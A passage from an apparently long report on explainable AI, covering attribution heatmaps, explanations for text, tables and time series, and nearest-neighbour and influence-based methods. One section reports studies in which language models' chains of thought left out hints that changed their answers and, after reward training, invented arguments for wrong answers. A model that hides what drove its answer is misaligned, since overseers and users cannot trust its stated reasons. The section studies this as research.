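The most convincing defence of these scores is that they can be useful without being reliable reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to words from the message headers, such as "Posting". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who sees this can check the data, remove the headers and retrain the classifier. The scores only have to suggest where to look, and a wrong suggestion wastes little of her time.

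A lender that has to give a refused applicant the principal reasons could list the features with the highest SHAP scores, but improving one of those features might make no difference to the decision. A counterfactual would avoid this problem by identifying a change that would reverse the refusal.

### Has faithfulness improved?

Recent studies give little sign of a general improvement, partly because the usual tests are themselves unreliable. One common test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels, such as noise or plausible image content. A developer could therefore make a favoured method look best by choosing a replacement that suits it. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a comparison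 in which the ranking of eight methods also varied with the type of network and the dataset. The paper concludes that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the method that produced them.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) instead used direct interventions, comparing the scores of 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. For both SHAP and integrated gradients, the correlation between the size of the scores and the size of the effects was only about 0.26 to 0.28. The scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effects, although the weights of a simple linear classifier did so moderately well (correlation 0.41). These were internal features rather than inputs such as income, so the figures may not apply to a loan decision.

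A more promising idea is to change the network instead of the explanation method. When SHAP or LIME removes a feature, the network often receives an input unlike anything in its training, so its output may mean little. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore calls a score faithful only if it predicts the effect of a specified kind of change within a stated margin, and if the network has been trained to handle that change. For instance, a network trained on texts with hidden words can give a meaningful output when a method hides one. Developers can then train for faithfulness and measure it, but a bank would have to retrain its network to benefit.

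## Why are network decisions harder to explain outside image processing?

Researchers designed most attribution methods for photos, where the scores are easy to display as a heatmap. If a network labels a photo as a lorikeet and the heatmap is brightest around the beak, most people would say that the network "looked at the beak". They can say this because they recognise the beak themselves, since the method produces only a score for each pixel.

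With data other than images, the viewer may have no concept for what a highlighted part shows. Few people could say what is special about a highlighted stretch of a heart trace or a highlighted line of code.

### What a heatmap of a photo leaves out

Even on a photo, a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what mattered about them. If it highlights a lorikeet's beak, the network might have responded to the orange colour, the curved shape or the brightness against the leaves behind it, and the heatmap could look the same in each case. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a user study in which heatmaps led people to notice the highlighted features and call them important. But a general property of the image, such as its lighting, has no particular location, and according to the study, highlights may lead people to overlook it.

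*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested how much people learn from heatmaps. The researchers used photos with captions written on them, and knew whether each network relied more on the picture or on the caption. Fifty people looked at heatmaps and judged which of the two mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For photos of taxis, the picture mattered more, but people either thought the caption did or saw no difference.

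A systematic review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), concludes that heatmaps do not generally help people perform better. They can help people notice a network's mistakes if the cause is in a specific part of the image. They are of little use when people can see where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was.

### Words that depend on each other

Decisions about text are hard to explain because words change each other's meaning, even though a word, unlike a pixel, has a meaning of its own. Suppose a classifier of film reviews gives "good" a score of 1, "not good" a score of −1, and "not" alone a score of 0, the same as an empty text. For the review "not good", the Shapley values are −1 for "not" and 0 for "good". A reader would conclude that "good" made no difference, although replacing it with "bad" would probably make the review positive.

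Word order matters too. "Funny, not sad" and "sad, not funny" contain the same words, and deleting them one at a time doesn't test the effect of their order. Deletion also leaves unnatural fragments such as "the film was not".

Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, point out that people overlook small flaws in an artificial image but easily notice them in a text. They therefore look for counterfactuals that still read naturally. In one example, a network classified the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says" as science and technology. Replacing "technologies" with "jobs" changed the class to business. So did another one-word change, which introduced "investment" and kept "technologies". Both counterfactuals are correct, but the first suggests that the headline's subject decided its class, and the second that a single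 financial word was enough to change it.

Their method uses separate classifiers that recognise topics to choose between such changes. It gives priority to changes that clearly add or remove a few topics, and lists those topics in the explanation. When it moved a headline about illegal film file traders to business by replacing "file" with "tax", the explanation listed entertainment and politics as added and cryptography as removed. In two user studies with 75 participants in total, people found it easier to predict the network's answer with these explanations than with those of rival methods. However, the topics come from the extra classifiers, so the network may not use them.

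### Tables and program code

Changing one column of a table at a time can create impossible cases, as in the earlier example of income and tax. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that an existing method of this kind produced medically inconsistent patients from breast cancer records. For example, changing only a patient's age from 50 to 75 could produce a 75-year-old who has not been through the menopause. They instead compared each patient with real patients whose records differed in at most two features. This avoids impossible cases, but an unusual patient may have no such match.

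Many columns also have names that mean nothing to most people. *SoK* (2022) applied several explanation methods to a classifier that detects malicious PDF files. The classifier's features included count_js, which counts pieces of JavaScript code, and pos_eof_min, which appears to record the position of an end-of-file marker. Most methods gave high scores to features that are known signs of malicious files, but ranked them in different orders. A security expert who reviewed the results wanted to know why these features were good predictors, and asked for a verbal explanation and real examples in which a feature had helped.

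Other detectors examine the program code directly. One might highlight an instruction that reads a phone's serial number. An analyst would know that malicious apps use this number to track their victims and that many harmless apps read it too, but the phone's owner would probably know neither. Almost anyone can judge whether the highlighted area of a photo is relevant, while only a specialist can judge the highlighted instruction.

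Specialists also have to decide which explanation method to trust. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) compared six methods on networks that detect malware or find software vulnerabilities, in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. They found significant differences between the methods when judging them on accuracy, speed, robustness and other criteria.

In some of these tasks, a network may not be the best choice anyway. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020) compared classifiers that identify which family a malicious Android app belongs to. On all five datasets, the neural network was more accurate than k-NN, by 0.3 to 8.9 percentage points, but a random forest was more accurate than the network.

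### Evidence that no single moment contains

A network may classify a sound recording or a heart trace by its rhythm, which no single reading can show. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, demonstrate this with a network simple enough to understand completely. It distinguishes waves that repeat about once a second from waves that repeat about four times a second. A wave can start at any point in its cycle, so any single reading could come from either class.

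The network has two filters, one that passes slow waves and one that passes fast waves. It replaces negative values in each filter's output with zero, then averages the result over the recording. A slow wave with a height of 1 gives an average of about 0.32 for the slow filter and almost 0 for the fast one.

Integrated gradients, applied to the readings, highlights moments at regular intervals. Someone who saw these stripes could not tell that the network had responded to the wave's speed. Kechris and colleagues therefore convert the recording into the frequencies it contains and score those instead. For features that are ordinary numbers, their formula is:

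IGᵢ = (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(T⁻¹(z′ + α(z − z′)))/∂zᵢ dα

Here T converts the readings into new features z, T⁻¹ converts them back into readings the network can process, and z′ is the baseline in the new form. A more general version covers frequencies, which require complex numbers. For the slow wave, only the frequency the network responds to, one cycle per second, gets a high score.

The explanation now makes sense only because someone knew to look for frequencies. To explain how a network detected epileptic seizures, Kechris and colleagues instead separated the brain signals into independent sources. An unsuitable conversion could leave the evidence as hard to recognise as before.

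*Lotus* (2026) tested a model on recordings from sleeping people by removing one range of frequencies at a time. Removing the slowest range, from 0.5 to 4 cycles per second, lowered accuracy by 16.0%. Removing any of three faster ranges lowered it by 3.0% or less. These results show which frequencies the model depends on across many recordings, but not why it classified a particular stretch of sleep as it did.

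Speech poses a similar problem. In *Time-Series Classification with Multivariate Statistical Dependence Features* (2026), the features for the spoken words "two" and "three" were very similar when computed from the sound wave itself, but much more distinct when computed from its frequencies.

Sometimes the class depends on several rhythms at once. *TimeSliver* (2026) uses artificial data in which two of six signals each contain a short, fast wave. The class depends on whether the sum of the two frequencies exceeds a threshold, so even a correct explanation of one wave wouldn't explain the decision.

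The evidence for a decision can also be the absence of something. A normal heartbeat begins with a small bump called the P-wave, which is absent in atrial fibrillation, so the correct explanation would highlight the flat stretch where the bump should have been. Frick, Glüge and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Medical Time Series Data*, tested this with artificial signals that dropped to zero in the important region. Integrated gradients and similar methods failed because they multiply by the input, which was zero. Occlusion replaces part of the signal with zeros and measures the effect, but this region was already zero, so nothing changed. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had done best on the other signals but also failed on these. A different baseline might help, but the user would have to know that zero was the wrong choice.

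### Finding the moment but not the measurement

Hospitals often record many measurements over time, such as a patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure. An explanation of a network's decision has to identify which measurements affected it and when. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested whether explanation methods could do this on 70 artificial datasets, typically with 50 features measured at 50 moments. They added a constant to certain readings in one class and subtracted it in the other, so they knew which readings carried information.

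The networks classified more than 95% of cases correctly, but most combinations of network and explanation method failed to identify the important readings. Many found the right moment but gave almost every feature at that moment a high score. A doctor would learn when something happened to the patient, but not whether the pulse or the temperature mattered. Hiding the highest-scoring readings often reduced accuracy only slightly more than hiding random readings.

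Ismail and colleagues improved the results substantially by splitting the task into two steps. They first hide each moment in turn and measure how much the scores change, then do the same for each feature, but only at the moments that proved important. The final score is the product of the two results. This helps locate readings but doesn't solve the problem of rhythms. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, also found flaws in the consistency and robustness of such explanations.

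### Which explanations people prefer

In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues compared which explanations people preferred across four kinds of data. They trained separate networks to classify photos, the sentiment of tweets, spoken words and heartbeats. Each question showed an input, the network's answer and two explanations, and participants chose the one they considered better. The researchers collected 4,970 valid responses from 455 people, who did not need any expertise in machine learning.

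The table shows how often people chose each method when it was one of the two options. A dash means the researchers did not test the method on that kind of data.

| Method | Photos | Tweets | Spoken words | Heart traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Anchor (a short if-then rule) | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |
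| Gradient heatmap | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |

People preferred explanations that showed similar examples for every type of input except tweets, where they preferred LIME's highlighted words. Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that LIME did well because its word scores were intuitive and easy to read. The similar tweets could seem unrelated to the original.

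Outside image processing, explanation methods often highlighted odd parts of the data, such as the silence in a recording of a word or the flat parts of a heart trace instead of the beats. Some did the same with photos, marking the sky as the reason for the label "aeroplane". People tended to dislike such explanations, but some may have correctly shown what the network used. A network can recognise aeroplanes by the sky, and a flat stretch of a heart trace can be evidence of a missing P-wave.

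Preference is therefore a poor measure of how well people understand a decision. Reviewers of *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020) raised this objection on its NeurIPS page. One argued that the study measured which explanations people agreed with, and another that it never defined "better". Reviewers also questioned asking laypeople to judge explanations of heart traces. Someone without medical training can see that three traces look alike, but not whether they share the feature that makes them abnormal. The dog-breed trials described earlier found that similar examples can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

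The percentages also can't show whether photos are easier to explain than sounds, because the study compared each explanation only with others for the same kind of data. Jeyakumar and colleagues left out tabular data because they thought developers usually use linear models or decision trees for it.

### Do images only seem easier?

Heatmaps of photos may be no more faithful than explanations of other data, and may only look better because people are good at finding meaning in pictures. The user study *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) provides some evidence for this. People were more likely to judge that a heatmap fitted an object when its values were close to all-or-nothing, so a heatmap's appearance can influence their judgement separately from whether it is correct. The tests by Bilodeau and colleagues also support this, since no attribution method predicted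 a network's behaviour well on images, while some did much better on certain tables.

But Ismail and colleagues found an advantage for image networks that can't be due to appearance, because they compared the scores with a known answer. They treated the same artificial recordings as images and trained a network of the type used for photos. Its heatmaps picked out the right features at the right moments, while those of a network designed for time series highlighted whole moments rather than individual features. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean everyone should treat recordings as images, since doing so often makes the classifier less accurate. The result also may not apply to photographs, because it comes from simple artificial patterns.

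Explanations are also easier to check when the input is a photo. Anyone can cover the lorikeet's beak, run the network again, and see whether the label changes and whether the altered photo still looks like a bird. Removing a rhythm from a heart trace requires special software, and only a cardiologist could say whether the result still looks like a heartbeat.

In many cases, a heatmap doesn't faithfully show how a network reached its decision, so people can't trust it just because it makes sense. Images are still easier to work with than other kinds of data, because people can understand what a heatmap refers to and test it.

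### Language models that state their reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought, and they can also explain an answer afterwards. This explanation may not describe what led to the answer, because the model produces it in the same way as any other text. For example, if a bank asks a model why it recommended refusing a loan, the model could write a clear paragraph about the applicant's debts even if something else led to the recommendation.

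In April 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. Researchers asked two models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

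In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on questions where following a wrong hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer. Anthropic notes that the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might need to write down more of what it uses to reach its answer.

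Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the first experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. In 10,276 cases, a hint changed a model's answer to the wrong one it suggested. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. Larger models were not clearly better. The type of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | How often models acknowledged it |
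|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Young's rate for DeepSeek R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. He gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and he counted more statements as acknowledgements. Classifying the texts differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, so these percentages are too uncertain to rank models precisely. But both studies found that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

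Users who read only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 cases for words that referred to the hint. These words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both the chain of thought and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. If a bank sent applicants only the model's final answer, many would not see the reason that affected their decision.

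### Do stated reasons predict what a model will do?

Tests with hints show what a model leaves out, but the rest of its explanation could still be useful. Mayne and colleagues therefore measured whether explanations help to predict a model's other answers. They described a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and recorded the model's answer and explanation. A second model then predicted how the first would answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

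gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that other models lack.

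However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered the car into the men. The explanation sounded like a general principle but did not mention sex, which had changed the decision. Such cases were not typical. In predictions of people's income, explanations were most often misleading about education and occupation, while sex and race made no difference.

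Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested this more directly by asking a model to change a text as little as possible so that its own answer would change, then giving it the edited text. If the answer changed, they counted the explanation as faithful. Across ten models from two older families, each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. For film reviews, replacing a few emotional words was often enough. When the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, the models often had to change who was involved or what happened.

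Asking the models to identify the key evidence before editing made their edits smaller and closer to what people considered important, but also less likely to change the answer. An instruction can therefore make explanations look more reasonable while making them less faithful.

Researchers haven't agreed on how to test whether the reasons a language model gives for an answer are faithful, meaning that they reflect how it reached the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the tests rely on different assumptions and may measure different aspects of faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit language models, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Asking for an explanation can also make the answers less accurate.

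AI companies publish little evidence about whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for this faithfulness. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not report results systematically in its safety reports.

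A bank could still test an individual explanation. If a language model's stated reason for recommending a refusal is the applicant's debts, the bank can lower the debts in the application and run the model again. It should run both versions several times, since the recommendation might vary even when the application stays the same. It should also change details that aren't in the explanation, such as the applicant's sex or address, because the hint experiments show that an important influence may be missing from it.

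## Can a neural network be made to explain itself through neighbours?

Several designs combine the learned representations that give neural networks much of their accuracy with k-NN, whose decisions a person can check. The network turns each case into a list of numbers, and the training examples with the most similar lists vote on the class. On photos, as described earlier, this vote can come within a few percentage points of the network's own accuracy. The neighbours faithfully explain the last step, because their votes produce the answer.

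### Neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, added a vote to ordinary trained networks. Their method runs every training example through the network and stores the output of each layer. For a new case, it finds the 75 training examples with the most similar outputs at each layer. It then tests each possible class j by counting the neighbours that belong to other classes:

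α(x, j) = number of neighbours of x, over all layers, whose class is not j

To decide whether a count is low, the method compares it with the counts for several hundred calibration cases, which are labelled cases kept out of training:

pⱼ(x) = share of calibration cases whose count for their true class is at least α(x, j)

The method predicts the class with the largest p. Papernot and McDaniel call this largest value the credibility of the prediction.

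Suppose a network has two layers, the method uses five neighbours at each, and the new case is an image of a digit. Seven of the ten neighbours are 4s and three are 9s, so three neighbours have a label other than "4" and seven have a label other than "9". If 60 of 100 calibration images have three or more neighbours whose labels differ from their own, and only two have seven or more, the method predicts a 4 with a credibility of 60%.

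The vote hardly affected accuracy:

| Images | Network alone | With the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Traffic signs | 93.4% | 93.6% |

Credibility was also a better warning of unfamiliar inputs than the network's confidence. When the researchers gave the digit network pictures of letters, its confidence averaged 33%, while credibility averaged 6%. When they gave the house-number network photos of animals and vehicles, the figures were 52% and 15%. Papernot and McDaniel also found wrong labels in the test data by looking for images where the vote strongly supported a class other than the label.

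But 75 neighbours per layer are too many to read as an explanation, since a network with four layers would have 300. In their best-known example, Papernot and McDaniel therefore showed only the ten nearest neighbours from the predicted class in the last inner layer. A widely used network had labelled a photo of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and earlier researchers had presented this as a case of racial bias. The ten neighbours were basketball players, seven of them black and three white, often with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the ball out of the photo, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours were white tennis players on grass.

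Papernot and McDaniel concluded that the ball had probably contributed to the first label, without ruling out bias. The neighbours alone couldn't show what caused the label, because they resembled the photo in several ways, including skin colour, arm position and white clothing. Cropping out the ball gave better evidence, because it showed what the network predicted without it.

### The same method on text

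Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, tried the method on six text classification tasks. Accuracy again changed little, by at most 0.4 percentage points. But the neighbours were no use as explanations. For film reviews and pairs of sentences, the researchers found none that made sense to a person.

The researchers instead used the neighbours' vote to score words. They removed one word at a time and measured how much the share of neighbours supporting the prediction fell. In film reviews of about 20 words, this highlighted 3.7 words on average, compared with 5.8 when they measured the fall in the network's confidence. The neighbour-based scores also reflected context better. The researchers put "terribly" into 66 positive reviews, in phrases such as "terribly impressive", and ranked the words in each review from most negative to most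 positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.1 when they used the gradient, which almost always made it the most negative word, and 7.9 when they used the neighbour-based scores.

The method fails when a review repeats itself. If four phrases all praise the film, removing one word leaves the neighbours almost unchanged, so no word gets a high score.

### Prototypes and their critics

A network can also compare each case with a small set of typical examples, called prototypes, instead of the whole training set. In 2018, Oscar Li, Cynthia Rudin and others built a network that learns a layer of prototypes and classifies each new case by its similarity to them. ProtoPNet, from 2019, compares parts of a photo with parts of training photos. It might classify a bird by matching the bird's head to one in a training photo.

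This is shorter than a list of 75 neighbours and shows where the similarity is. However, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the network can treat two image parts as similar when a person would not. Specially designed noise could mislead ProtoPNet's comparisons, and so could the slight distortions from JPEG compression. The network might therefore match two bird heads because of traces of compression, while a user would naturally assume that it had compared their shape or colour.

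### Training the network for the vote

Papernot and McDaniel added the vote after training, so their networks had not learned to place useful neighbours close together. NN-kNN, a design by Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, trains the representation and the vote together. Each stored case c has a learned range, b, and a learned weight. Its activation depends on its distance d from the new case:

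activation = σ(8(b − d)/B − 4), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ)

Every case starts with the range B. If b still equals B, a stored case identical to the new one has an activation of 0.98. The activation falls to 0.5 at half the range and 0.02 at its edge. Each case adds its activation, multiplied by its weight, to the score for its class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Unlike ordinary k-NN, which always finds k neighbours, NN-kNN barely activates any case if all of them are far from the new one.

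| Classifier | CIFAR-10 photos | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.9% | 87.5% |
| NN-kNN, trained with its network | 68.8% | 86.7% |
| k-NN on the ordinary network's features | 64.7% | 86.9% |
| k-NN on raw pixels | 33.9% | 46.9% |

NN-kNN was almost as accurate as the ordinary network, but that network was very small, so the experiment doesn't show whether NN-kNN could match the far more accurate networks described earlier. The researchers also used test accuracy to decide when to stop training, which probably makes all the trained models look slightly more accurate than they are.

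NN-kNN explains a decision by listing the stored cases with the highest activations. For the review "I loved looking at this movie", the top case was "I loved this film", labelled "very positive", with an activation of 0.47. The next was a sarcastic remark about not rushing to the cinema, labelled "negative", with an activation of 0.17. NN-kNN correctly rated the review "positive". Neither case had that label, so less active cases must have made the difference, and someone who saw only the top two could not have worked out the answer. Ye, Leake and colleagues have not yet formally tested how well people understand such explanations.

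*Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2024) presents ModernNCA, a neural network for tables. It predicts a weighted average of the labels of all training examples, and a label's weight falls exponentially with its example's distance from the new case in the learned representation. During training, each case is left out of its own prediction, so the network can only succeed by moving cases with the same outcome closer together.

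Across 300 datasets, ModernNCA was clearly better than ordinary k-NN on 79% and clearly worse on 14%. Against CatBoost, a leading version of boosted trees, it won on 38%, lost on 35% and tied on the rest. So a neighbour vote can compete with the best traditional methods if a network learns the distance. But if a bank had 10,000 records, each decision would use 10,000 weights, and the method doesn't guarantee that only a few of them matter.

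### A pretrained network with a readable last step

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, measured how many examples matter. Their method, KernelICL, starts from TabICL, one of the pretrained networks that take a dataset's labelled examples as part of their input. It replaces TabICL's opaque final layer with a weighted average of the training labels:

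ŷ(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = K(h(x), h(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ K(h(x), h(xⱼ))

For a loan, yᵢ is 1 if borrower i repaid and 0 if not. h is the network's representation of a case, and K turns the similarity of two representations into a number. In the version closest to k-NN, K is 1 for the k nearest examples and 0 for the others, so ŷ is the share of those k borrowers who repaid. A Gaussian version gives every example some weight, which falls smoothly with distance.

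TabICL normally processes stored and new cases differently, so two identical borrowers could get different representations. KernelICL therefore processes the stored cases a second time as if they were new. This can nearly double the time needed to compute the representations, but it ensures that a distance of zero indicates identical representations. The second pass also improved accuracy.

The researchers measure how widely the votes are spread using perplexity, exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ). If five examples have equal weight and the rest have none, the perplexity is 5. The table shows average results on 55 two-class datasets, with perplexity given as a share of the number of training examples.

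| Last step | Accuracy | Share of training examples that effectively vote |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque layer | 82.91% | – |
| Gaussian weights, tuned | 82.87% | 28.6% |
| k nearest, k tuned | 82.79% | 11.9% |
| Five nearest | 81.28% | 0.3% |

Replacing the opaque layer with a tuned vote barely reduced accuracy. But at a bank with 10,000 records, a vote spread over 12% of the examples would involve about 1,200 borrowers' records, far too many for a loan officer to read. An officer could read five, but using only five neighbours lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points compared with the opaque layer.

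Even so, five neighbours did about as well as boosted trees with default settings, which were right 80.5% to 81.5% of the time. When both methods used equally few examples to vote, KernelICL was about 5 points more accurate than ordinary k-NN, partly because its learned representation can ignore irrelevant features. On artificial data with two useful features and 18 random ones, the random features badly affected ordinary k-NN but not KernelICL.

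The researchers looked more closely at a dataset of patients tested for diabetes. With five neighbours, KernelICL classified 75.3% of 154 test patients correctly, while ordinary k-NN classified 68.8% correctly. The difference is only ten patients, so some of it may be due to chance. The researchers then measured how much patients differed from their neighbours on each feature. In the table, 1 is the method's average over all features, and a lower number means patients were more like their neighbours.

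| Feature | Ordinary k-NN | KernelICL |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 1.21 | 0.59 |
| Body mass index | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| Age | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Insulin | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| Skin thickness | 0.71 | 1.18 |

KernelICL chose neighbours with similar glucose levels and body mass, which doctors consider the main risk factors among these features. It gave less weight to insulin and skin thickness, possibly because many of these values are missing from the dataset and appear as zeros, which make patients look alike when they may not be. Miftachov and colleagues caution that only further clinical work could show whether the network has learned anything about the causes of diabetes.

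### Has the opacity moved into the distance?

In all these designs, the step before the vote, where the network computes which patients are similar, is still hard to explain. A doctor can see which five patients voted, but not why the network rated them as similar to hers. In ordinary k-NN, she could look up the distance formula and argue that it gives age too much weight. KernelICL's distance compares 512 unnamed numbers, each produced by many layers of calculation.

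The diabetes table is only a partial answer to this objection, because it shows an average over 154 patients, and a particular pair may have been close for a different reason. The network also computes each patient's representation from the whole set of labelled examples, so the distance between two patients can change when the hospital adds another patient to that set.

A good representation can make the neighbours less informative. In the fraud network described earlier, a nearest-neighbour vote on the final score is always right. But every flagged application has the same score, so the choice of five neighbours to show would be arbitrary. The network would have made the decision before the vote. Real networks don't usually go this far, but training rewards them for bringing cases of the same class together. Papernot and McDaniel found that the neighbours' labels became more uniform from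 layer to layer.

The objection therefore holds for the distance, but the doctor can still check the vote as she would in ordinary k-NN. She can spot a wrong record, a close vote or neighbours unlike her patient.

### Ways to explain a learned distance

One reply is to use a simpler distance. Ye, Yin and colleagues also tested a version of their method that represents each case only by weighted sums of the original features. On 27 classification datasets, it had an average rank of 2.96, compared with 3.00 for an ordinary neural network. Suppose a bank's learned representation is a single sum, income minus twice the debt, in thousands of euros. The applicant from the earlier example scores 20 and borrower A scores 24. The distance is 4, of which A's higher income contributes 2 and A's lower debt contributes 2. A loan officer can understand and dispute this breakdown. With more sums and features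 the explanation gets longer, but every term still refers to named features. However, adding nonlinear layers improved accuracy on classification tasks, so the simpler distance gives up some accuracy.

Another option is to choose the neighbours with an opaque distance but make the decision with an interpretable model. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) selects the training rows that are most similar in a network's representation, gives closer ones more weight and fits a linear model to them. For a loan, such a model could show how much income and debt mattered among borrowers like the applicant, but not why the network's representation places those borrowers close to the applicant.

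*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) proposes heatmaps that show which parts of the training images affected a prediction. The researchers checked the heatmaps by masking parts of those images and retraining the network. Such a heatmap could show that the ball in the basketball photos affected the prediction and the players' arms did not. It would still be a post-hoc explanation, with the same weaknesses as other heatmaps.

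The most reliable check is to change the case and see whether its neighbours change, as Papernot and McDaniel did by removing the football. A hospital could raise a patient's recorded glucose level, run the classifier again and compare the two lists of neighbours. This shows exactly how one change affects the neighbours, but not which features determine similarity in the network overall.

### Similar examples and influential examples

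People who see a list of neighbours may also assume that these are the training examples that taught the network its answer. That is a different question. A training example is influential if leaving it out would change what the model does. Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, define the influence of example i on a case x with known class y as:

Δᵢ = L(f(x; D without i), y) − L(f(x; D), y)

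D is the set of labelled examples, f is the model's prediction, and L measures how wrong it is. A positive value means the example helped, because the prediction gets worse without it.

Even in ordinary k-NN, a neighbour can vote for the predicted class without individually affecting it. If three neighbours all repaid their loans, they decide the prediction together, but deleting any one of them still leaves a majority for repayment.

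Every training example helps to set a neural network's weights, so measuring one example's influence exactly would mean training the network again without it. Because training involves chance, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proposes measuring how an example changes the range of likely results.

In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted a statistical shortcut, called influence functions, to estimate the effect without retraining:

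influence of i on x ≈ ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

Here ∇L(i) describes how the error on example i changes with each weight, ∇L(x) does the same for the new case, and H describes how the slope of the total training error changes with the weights. The result is positive if adjusting the weights to suit example i also reduces the error on x. H has an entry for every pair of weights. According to *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021), storing H for BERT, a language model from 2018, would take about 12 million gigabytes. Researchers therefore have to approximate it.

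The formula becomes much simpler for a linear model on top of fixed representations, which is what Benihaddadene and colleagues use:

influence of i on x = (mₓᵀ H⁻¹ mᵢ) × (rₓᵀ rᵢ)

Here m stands for the representations and r for the model's errors, so influence is roughly the similarity between two cases multiplied by how far their errors agree. Suppose the model gave an applicant a 60% chance of repaying and she did repay, so its error was 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Three stored borrowers are equally similar to her.

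| Stored borrower | Predicted chance of repaying | Error | Product of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 95% | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| Repaid | 40% | −0.60 | 0.24 |
| Defaulted | 50% | 0.50 | −0.20 |

Two of the borrowers repaid, and the one the model had rated unlikely to repay has 12 times as much influence as the one it had rated likely to. The third borrower, who defaulted, made the prediction worse. A list of neighbours would present all three as equally relevant.

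### How far similarity and influence agree

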